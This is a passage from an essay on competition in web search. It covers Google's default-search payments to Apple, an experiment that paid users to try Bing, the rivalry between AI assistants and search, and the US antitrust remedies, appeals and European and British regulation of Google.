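That percentage determines when the deal is worthwhile. Suppose searches in Safari earn Google $100, of which it keeps $64 under the deal. If it stopped paying and Apple made Bing the default, Google would keep all the revenue from people who switched back, so it would be worse off only if it lost more than $36. If Apple instead asked everyone to pick a search engine and nearly all of them picked Google, Google would keep nearly the whole $100, and the payment would have been a waste. So the payment makes sense mainly as a way to stop a rival from becoming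 the default. In modelling from 2020 that the court cited, Google projected that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of its iPhone queries if Apple replaced it as the default.

Hovenkamp adds that such payments may discourage Apple from building its own search engine. Apple would have to spend billions of dollars a year on one and would lose its income from Google.

### Can a small inconvenience keep people on Google?

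Changing the default takes a minute in the settings menu, which makes $26 billion look like a strange thing to spend. Hovenkamp's model offers one explanation. It has two search engines and a population of users who lean towards one or the other to different degrees. Making one engine the default raises its share by

σ ÷ 2(t − η)

if the amount of advertising on each stays the same. Here σ is the cost to the user of switching, t is how much users care about the differences between the engines, and η is how much an engine improves as it gains users. With σ = 0.1 and t = 1, a default is worth 5 percentage points if extra users don't improve the engine at all (η = 0). It is worth 10 points if η = 0.5 and 50 points if η = 0.9, because each user who stays with the default makes the other engine slightly worse, which drives away a few more.

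In the model, a dominant engine with the default also shows more ads, because it can annoy people more before they leave. But the model explains the large effect of defaults only if η is high, and studies of click data suggest that η is low for an engine of Bing's size. If so, the effect must have mostly other causes.

### Paying people to use Bing

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in spring 2024 to look for that source. They recruited 2,354 Americans who used Chrome or Microsoft Edge on a computer and had them install an extension that recorded which search engine they used. The results come from the 1,461 who passed all the checks and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them were Google users, whom the researchers randomly assigned to different treatments.

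| What happened to Google users | Share who switched to Bing | Share of those switchers who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose a default search engine | 1.2% | not applicable |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose | 58% | 33% |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left alone | 81% | 46% after two months |

When people simply had to choose a search engine, almost all chose Google, even though 56 percent of Google users had said that one reason they used it was that it was their browser's default. But a third of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep it once the payment ended. In an exit survey, 66 percent of those who stayed said that Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said that they had got used to it.

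Google users had expected Bing to be bad without having used it much. The researchers tested this by secretly reversing the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page for some participants, so that the worst links came first. These participants rated the relevance of Bing's links about as poorly as they had before trying it, while those who used the real Bing raised their ratings. Bing users who tried Google didn't change their minds much, presumably because they already knew what it was like.

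The two-day group shows the effect of inattention, where people don't think about which search engine they are using, even if they would prefer another. Nobody reminded this group to switch back. Two months later, 42 percent of those still on Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38 percent said they preferred Bing. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of people never reconsider their search engine.

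Although a third of people pay no attention, making everyone choose barely helps Bing, because most inattentive people on Chrome would have picked Google anyway. Inattention also keeps some Edge users on Bing, which is the default there. When Bing users had to choose, 14 percent switched to Google.

Many people were close to indifferent between Google and Bing. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks moved 31 percent of searches there. But $25 moved only 74 percent, so some people wouldn't give up Google even for that much.

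### How much of Google's share depends on this?

Allcott and colleagues used the results to model the US desktop search market, with only Google and Bing in it. In the model, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent, leaving Google with 76 percent. A choice screen on Chrome, which removes the first two but not the mistaken beliefs, would add only 1.3 points to Bing's share. Most of the gain therefore comes from people learning what Bing is like.

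Making Bing the default on every browser would have a much larger effect. Google's share would fall from 89 to 50 percent, a loss of 44 percent of its searches. That is a little more than the 36 percent of revenue it gives Apple, so even on these figures the Apple deal about pays for itself. This comparison is rough because the model covers computers, while most of Apple's value to Google is on phones. People would also be worse off by about $73 a year each, according to the model, since many would stay on Bing despite strongly preferring Google.

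Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Google has had to offer Android users in Europe, Russia and Turkey a choice of search engine. Hovenkamp cites research that found Google lost from less than 2 percent to 12 percent of the market, depending on the country and the design of the choice screen.

The experiment covers only computers, and changing the default may be harder on a phone. The participants were younger and better educated than most Americans, and people who take surveys for money are probably more willing than most to change search engines for $10. Besides the team's other ties to Microsoft and Google, one of the authors, Matthew Gentzkow, has belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. Microsoft had no right to review the paper, according to the authors' summary on ProMarket, a site at the University of Chicago's business school. The findings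 don't seem to favour either company, since Google can cite the 1.2 percent and Microsoft the 33 percent.

People gave the sabotaged version of Bing worse ratings, but the researchers couldn't detect a fall in the share who kept using it. They estimated a drop of 3.4 points, with a margin of error that included both zero and a drop of about 9. If people hardly react when results get worse, a rival can't expect to win them over with slightly better ones.

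### Do the same forces hold back chatbots?

Nobody has run this experiment with chatbots, so the answer has to be an inference from Bing.

I think Google's defaults protect it less against ChatGPT than against Bing, mainly because defaults work by keeping people from trying the alternative. Bing did roughly the same job as Google, so few people were curious enough to try it. ChatGPT could write a letter or explain a contract, and hundreds of millions of people went to its website or downloaded its app without any browser or phone sending them there, so they already know how good it is.

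People also don't have to give up Google to use a chatbot. Before the experiment, the Google users in it did 98 percent of their searches on Google, so Bing could gain only by replacing Google. Most ChatGPT users still use Google and can choose between the two for each question. Google pays Apple to be the default where people search without thinking, but that doesn't stop them from deliberately taking questions elsewhere.

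The default still matters for quick questions and for people who never reconsider it. If a third of people never reconsider their search engine, many will also use whatever AI it shows them.

The comparison with Bing is discouraging for local models. Most people have never tried one and may think local models are worse than they are, and nobody is offering them money to install one.

Habit could eventually protect ChatGPT as well. Someone who has used it daily for two years may underrate Gemini for the same reason that Google users underrated Bing. If so, Google's best response is to get people to try Gemini, and few companies are in a better position to do that.

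### AI inside the search box

In May 2026 Google redesigned its search box to expand for long questions and accept pictures, videos and files. According to EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026), the redesign was the biggest change to the box in 25 years. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the firm, thinks Google wins if it can persuade people they don't need to go elsewhere for AI answers.

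By then, Google's AI answers reached more people than any chatbot. Dropwatch's *The signal* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai gave figures of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and 1 billion for AI Mode that month at I/O, Google's annual developer conference. The Overviews figure is weak evidence of demand, because Overviews appear whether or not the searcher wants them. The AI Mode figure is better evidence, though it presumably includes people who opened it only once in a month.

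An experiment at Baidu, the Chinese search company, suggests that AI answers can bring people back to a search engine slightly more often. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language-model programs split a hard question into steps, search for each one and write a single answer. When Baidu tried it on 1 percent of its live traffic, daily users rose 1.85 percent, page views 1.04 percent and time spent 0.52 percent compared with the old system. People also rewrote their queries 1.45 percent less often, a sign that they were finding what they wanted. All four differences were statistically significant.

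These gains are small, but Baidu has enough traffic to detect them. Agarwal and Sen's experiment on AI Overviews was too small to detect a change of 1 or 2 percent, so the two results don't conflict.

Baidu also had professional raters compare answers without knowing which system had produced them. On complex questions, the AI system's share of wins was 13 percentage points higher than its share of losses, and on moderately complex ones it was 5 points higher. The two systems tied on simple questions, such as the height of Mount Tai, so AI answers added nothing on the questions that a small local model handles best.

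The whole team works for Baidu, and the paper doesn't report how long the test ran or, more importantly for Google, what happened to advertising income.

### Gemini against ChatGPT

Google also offers Gemini as a separate app that competes directly with ChatGPT. It had 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and 650 million that October, a figure that SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) takes from Alphabet. The app passed a billion in August 2026. Google could promote it through its other products, 13 of which already had more than a billion users each in May 2026, according to Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026).

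Distribution probably explains much of the Gemini app's growth to a billion monthly users. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* attributes most of the growth to the installation of Gemini on Android devices. Over 100 million people use the app on iPhones, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), which leaves roughly nine in ten on Android or the web. The timing also fits this explanation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*, the app reached a billion users when Google's next flagship model was late and rivals had released several models that were considered stronger.

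The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in the spring of 2026, when Google was claiming 900 million. The firm estimated that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion and Anthropic's Claude had 245 million, according to 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026).

ChatGPT's market share fell from 65.3 percent in December 2024 to 46.4 percent at the end of May 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by John (2026) in *ChatGpt's market share falls below 50%, competitors advance*. Gemini had 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent at the end of May.

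ChatGPT's audience grew even as its share fell. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion in all three cases, so the firm seems to have added up the users of every assistant, counting someone who uses two of them twice. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall when its users start using a second assistant, even if they keep using ChatGPT. The shares also don't measure how much people use each assistant. Someone who asks ChatGPT 20 questions a day and tries Gemini once a month counts as one user of each.

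Claude's growth suggests that distribution doesn't decide everything. John reports that it went from 60 million to 245 million users in five months, without a phone or a search engine of its own to promote it. That same spring, some people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon. People evidently can change assistants quickly when they have a reason to, which makes any lead less secure, including Google's.

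Even if Gemini beat all its rivals, Google would hold on to its users better than its revenue. Someone who asks the Gemini app about heat pumps instead of searching still uses Google, but doesn't see the usual results page with ads.

### The models inside Chrome and Android

Google has two kinds of AI in its browser. Gemini in Chrome is a hosted assistant that can answer questions about the page someone is reading. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) reports that the assistant began reaching Android phones that month, and also announces Pixel 11 phones with hardware designed for Gemini. Gemini Nano runs locally, both in the browser and on recent Android phones.

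Google has no reason to let Nano answer questions that would otherwise bring up ads, but it could cut its costs by letting Nano answer the ones that earn it nothing.

### What Apple gets from Gemini

Apple and Google announced in a January 2026 joint statement, published by Google (2026), that the next generation of Apple's own models would be based on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. The companies didn't disclose the terms of the multiyear deal, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Google pays Apple about 20 times as much for the search default.

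The deal doesn't put Google's assistant on the iPhone. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June that Apple uses none of it, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). An Apple vice-president said the company trained its models on its own data, then refined them using Gemini's outputs (MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026)). This technique, called distillation, teaches one model to imitate a stronger one's answers. Some of the resulting models run on the phone. The most capable runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, where Apple says it has the same privacy guarantees as on Apple's own servers.

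Google is a supplier for the new Siri, and Apple decides what people see. The app for the new Siri, which Apple presented as part of iOS 27, opens on Siri and lets people switch quickly to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the EU is excluded, so European users may not get it at all for now.

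Google's search payment gives Apple a reason to limit which questions Siri answers. Apple loses nothing when Siri tells someone how many grams are in an ounce, because that search wouldn't have carried an ad. But if Siri tells them which boots to buy, Apple loses 36 percent of whatever Google would have earned from the search. Unless Apple finds its own way to make money from such answers, it earns more by sending shoppers to Google. I haven't seen evidence that Apple designs Siri around this incentive, but the default payment could protect Google from Apple's assistant as well as from Bing.

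### When distribution wasn't enough

Siri is also the clearest case of a built-in assistant that people passed over for a rival. It had been on every new iPhone for 11 years when ChatGPT appeared, and iPhone owners downloaded ChatGPT anyway. Apple's improved version then took longer than expected, and the company had to explain the delay in June (Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Google Assistant was on most Android phones in 2022, and it didn't stop their owners from trying ChatGPT either.

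Microsoft has put its browser and search engine on Windows computers for years, yet 95 percent of the people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used Chrome, which most of them must have downloaded. Few of them used computers managed by an employer, where Edge is probably more common. Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Sensor Tower still put Meta AI's market share below 5 percent. The firm may not count people who use the assistant inside those apps, however.

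Google's social network, Google+, failed even though Google promoted it through Gmail and YouTube from 2011 and it had plenty of registered users. When Google announced in 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it said that 90 percent of visits lasted less than five seconds. A large company can get people to try a product once, so Gemini's billion monthly users are weaker evidence of its success than they seem. How often those people come back would be better evidence.

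The most direct sign that the search default is losing value came in May 2025, when Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified that searches in Safari had fallen the previous month for the first time in 22 years. He blamed AI. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7 percent that day. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

Both statements could be true, since people with iPhones can also search in Google's own app. Neither company published the numbers. Cue had a reason to stress the threat from AI, because he was testifying while the court considered banning the payments to Apple, and a ban would look less necessary if the market was already changing. He expected Apple to add AI search services to Safari's list of choices, but didn't think any of them would be the default.

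## Could courts and regulators open Google's index and default positions?

A US judge has ordered Google to share some of its index and click data with rivals and to supply them with search results for up to five years. He left Google free to pay Apple and others to be the default search engine. The order took effect in February 2026, but in October the two sides were still arguing over the licence for the search results, and both have appealed.

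### The 2024 ruling

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to keep one by shutting out its rivals. In October 2020, the Justice Department and a group of states accused Google of doing this. On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with the results.

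The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) summarises the trial judge's reasoning that Google's contracts helped it win the next ones. The contracts closed about half of the search market to rivals. With fewer searches to learn from, the rivals couldn't improve their results, so they attracted fewer users and earned less from ads. They then couldn't outbid Google when the contracts came up for renewal, and Google paid for the new contracts with the profits from the old ones. Google's share of US queries rose from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020.

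Judge Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine, but he objected to its exclusive contracts because they gave rivals little chance to become as good. The weakest part of his argument is the claim that more data would make rivals much better, since the study of Bing's records found that more data would improve its results only slightly. There is stronger evidence that the contracts also kept people from trying other search engines.

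### What Google has to do now

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, or to make it sell Android if other measures failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He set out the detailed terms in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed on 5 December and which lasts six years from February 2026.

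| | What Google must do or stop doing | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone makers | Stop tying its Play app store to Search, Chrome or Gemini, and stop making payments depend on leaving out rivals | Pay to have its apps installed |
| Defaults | End every agreement within a year | Pay to be the default |
| Index | Share a list of web addresses with some facts about each | Keep its ranking signals |
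| Click data | Share the data behind two ranking systems, at least twice | Keep its algorithms and trained models |
| Search results | Supply them to approved rivals under five-year licences | Refuse to go above a cap, which starts at 40 percent of a rival's queries |

Under the rules on defaults, Google can't make a payment for one place on a device depend on getting another. Apple could therefore sell Google the default in Safari and another company the default in Siri on the same iPhone. It could also choose different defaults for iPhones and Macs. Google can't stop Apple from promoting other search engines or AI products.

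For each page in its index, Google has to give rivals only the web address, the dates when it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score, a note of duplicates and whether the page is for phones or computers. A rival still has to download the text itself. The list would tell a small company such as Brave about pages it has never found, and the spam score might help it recognise a fraudster's copy of the credit union's website. But the judgment sets no schedule for updating the list, and crawl dates go out of date quickly.

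The click data is more valuable than the index list. It covers Glue, Google's record of queries and what people did with the results, and RankEmbed, the system that matches queries and pages by meaning. Google must provide both the click data and the index list at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more copy.

Google only has to offer approved rivals its search results on terms as good as those it gives other customers. The results include maps, images and local listings, and a rival can choose which queries to send. The cap on queries falls over the five years because Mehta expects rivals to build their own search engines in the meantime. According to Mondaq, rivals can't use the results to train language models.

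### Who can get the data

Google wanted generative AI products excluded from the remedies because they were outside the two markets in the case. Mehta refused, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that chatbots with web search retrieve information much as search engines do, and that Google shouldn't be able to extend its dominance to them. A company can apply to benefit from the remedies if it offers, or might start offering, a search engine, search ads or an AI product that answers questions on a wide range of subjects.

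It then has to meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search ads, and pose no risk to US national security. The last condition could exclude the Chinese developers of many of the best open-weight models. Approval lasts a year. The government called yearly renewal red tape, but Mehta sided with Google, which feared that a company might get the data and then drop its plans to compete. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble renewing.

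### How AI softened the remedies

Generative AI led Mehta to make his ruling cover more companies and also to be more cautious. In 2024 he had found that investors avoided search. A year later, he said companies were putting "hundreds of billions of dollars" into AI products that threatened traditional search, as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. If the market was already changing, he had less need to break up Google.

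He allowed the default payments mainly because he thought a ban would harm the companies that receive them. He also refused a partial ban for lack of evidence, but said he might return to the question.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* says the remedies won't meaningfully address the payments, which were the conduct on trial. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) doubts that Apple, Samsung and Verizon need protecting. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government.

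The evidence since then partly supports Mehta. ChatGPT's growth shows that an AI company can win users despite Google's defaults, but Gemini's growth shows that Google's control of distribution still matters a lot.

### The appeals

Google filed a notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. In Mulholland (2026), *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, the company says that people use Google because they want to, and that sharing data would put Americans' privacy at risk. The government and the states appealed the remedies on 3 February (Berg, 2026, *DOJ, AGs Lodge Cross-Appeal Over Google Search Remedies*).

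Google argues that it won customers by being better, and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best results and would earn them the most, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Mozilla's history gives this some support, since it made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014 and went back to Google three years later. In October Google told the court that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). It also argues that a contract can't be exclusive if the other company may still deal with rivals.

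The government relies on the same court's 2001 decision against Microsoft, in which the judges treated contracts as exclusive when they made one browser the default or controlled the most efficient way to reach users, even though people could still download another. The government says having a better product doesn't entitle a company to block its rivals' route to customers.

In its own appeal, the government claims that Mehta made one legal error by considering the harm to Google's partners without first deciding whether anything short of a payment ban would restore competition. Under *du Pont*, a 1961 Supreme Court decision, a court must first ask what would restore competition, and can consider hardship to other companies only when choosing between remedies that would do so. The government quotes Mehta's own finding that, without a ban, device makers and browsers would tend to stay with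 Google because it can pay more.

Mehta's answer was that an exclusionary act doesn't by itself justify every possible remedy, and that each remedy needs evidence behind it. But he also wrote, citing *du Pont*, that courts should resolve doubts in the government's favour, so the appeal court could reasonably ask why he didn't do that in this case.

The government filed this brief in July (MLex (2026)) and the final version in October. It wants a quick decision partly because it fears that Google will use its search profits to defeat new AI rivals while they are still a threat. The states similarly argued in October that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

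Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, and it had not taken place by 5 December. If Google wins on the main question, the whole judgment will be overturned. If the government wins its own appeal, Mehta will probably have to reconsider the ban, but he could still decline to impose it.

### A slow start

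In May 2026 Mehta refused to pause the data sharing during the appeal. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that he refused because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet show what harm it would do. Google can ask again once the sharing gets close.

A five-person Technical Committee does much of the work, recommending which rivals to approve, what privacy protections to use and how fast the cap should fall. The court appointed its last two members in May. Later that month, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) allowed Google to see rivals' confidential information only if the committee had relied on it, with further limits for business plans. Mehta worried that companies would withhold information if Google automatically received whatever they told the committee.

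The judgment called for a standard licence for search results by early April. The government submitted its proposal, along with Google's objections, on 13 October (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*). Google also complained that the enforcers were going beyond Mehta's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). More reports to the court followed in October and November.

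The delay matters because AI is changing quickly. In April, Mehta wondered aloud whether new technology would force more changes to his order, according to Law360. In *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies*, the campaign group Public Knowledge fears that two or three years of appeals would let Google lock up the distribution of AI as it did with search. The ban on exclusive AI deals, which Google didn't ask the court to pause, should make that harder.

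### Europe and Britain

Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair and non-discriminatory terms, with personal data anonymised. Unlike the US judgment, the act doesn't expire after six years.

Anonymising Google's search data makes it less useful to small search engines. Google's European dataset left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo complained in 2024 that this removed about 99 percent of queries, presumably counting distinct queries rather than total searches. There is a good reason for some such limit, because a rare query can identify the person who typed it, but small search engines need the most help with rare queries. The American committee faces the same problem.

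The act gives this right to "online search engines", and the EU adopted it shortly before ChatGPT came out. In January 2026 the European Commission opened six-month proceedings to spell out what Google must do, including whether AI chatbot providers could have the data. ChatGPT, which searches the web when asked, has a fairly good claim to be a search engine. A program on someone's laptop that sends its queries to Brave has a much weaker claim. The US judgment avoids this argument by naming AI products.

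In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini app. In January 2026 the CMA proposed its first rules, on fair ranking, choice screens, letting people move their search data elsewhere, and letting publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without leaving its ordinary results.

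None of these measures would give rivals Google's click data. Letting people move their search data could help a local assistant a little, because the assistant could learn its owner's interests from years of searches without sending those searches to anyone.

### How much would the remedies change?

Allcott and colleagues' work suggests that data sharing and choice screens, the measures regulators like best, would do little for Bing, and that getting people to try it would do far more. The government asked for a Google-funded publicity campaign that could have paid people to try a rival, but Mehta rejected the proposal.

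Data sharing should help smaller companies more. The Bing formula predicts that Google's data would raise the click rate on the top result by nearly 5 percentage points for a search engine with a hundredth of Bing's data, almost four times the gain for Bing. The 5-point estimate is an upper limit, because companies may get the data only twice and with the rarest queries removed.

Vladimir Prelovac, who founded the paid search engine Kagi, is more optimistic and expects access to an index to bring many new search services. A new company could then compete on ranking, privacy or price without first crawling the web. Prelovac has an interest in making this prediction because Kagi would benefit, but the model of Google and Bing includes no new companies, so its results don't rule out his prediction.

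Past cases suggest that access to an index helps new search services start but doesn't bring them many users. DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant all started by relying on other companies' results, and none took more than a few percent of searches. AI assistants could do better, since people already have a reason to try them.

A payment ban would have larger effects, some of them odd. Suppose searches in Safari earn Google $100, of which Apple gets $36, and Bing would earn 60 cents from searches that earn Google a dollar. Under the same model, Google would lose about 44 percent of those searches if Bing became the default, so Bing would earn about $26. Microsoft can't sensibly pay Apple more than that, so Google wins today with its $36.

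With a ban, Google could offer nothing, and Apple might accept $20 from Microsoft.

| | Google keeps | Apple gets |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $64 | $36 |
| Ban, and Apple switches to Bing | $56 | $20 |
| Ban, and Apple stays with Google | $100 | nothing |

In the second case Google loses nearly half its searches in Safari but only an eighth of its income from them. In the third its income rises. The 60-cent figure is invented and the model covers only desktop computers, but the example shows why both sides have a point, because a ban could move many searches to rivals and Apple could bear most of the cost.

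### What would help a local or open assistant?

The American order gives very little directly to someone running an open model at home, who can't realistically become an approved competitor. An approved company can't resell Google's results to such users either, because queries that reach the company through another service don't qualify.

A company that ships a local assistant could apply, but its queries would have to come from human users. The judgment excludes "synthetic queries" without defining them. If someone asks where to get their father's tablets tonight and the model turns that into "pharmacy open late Leeds", a program has written the query on the person's behalf. The exclusion may be meant only for companies that send Google automated queries to study its results. If it also covers queries that a model writes for its user, it would shut out most assistants, hosted or local.

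The judgment also leaves for later how to count queries toward the cap, which is 40% in the first year. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a local model answers 45 by itself and needs the web for 55. If all 100 count as queries, Google's results could cover 40 of the 55, and the company would need another index for the other 15. If only the 55 count, Google's results could cover 22, and the company would need another index for 33.

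Open projects would also have trouble using the click data, because an approved company has to promise not to share it, and anyone can copy an open project's software. It is unclear whether a company could publish a ranking model trained on the data.

The index remedy that would help local assistants most is requiring Google to sell its results to any program, query by query, at a regulated price. Neither Judge Mehta's ruling nor the EU's data-sharing rule requires this. Even if one did, that alone wouldn't bring local assistants to most people, because the trouble of setting one up is a bigger obstacle than the cost of searches.

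So the rules on phones and browsers probably matter more. Google can no longer withhold its payments or the Play store from phone makers that include a rival's AI product, so Samsung could install an open assistant and keep both. But a phone maker that gets a share of Google's search revenue has the same reason as Apple to send shoppers to Google. A ban on these payments would remove that reason, although a deal with Microsoft could restore a weaker version of it. Of the remedies under discussion, the ban would probably help local assistants most, though nobody has tested this. It would also take away most of the income of Mozilla, one of the companies most likely to put an open assistant in its browser.
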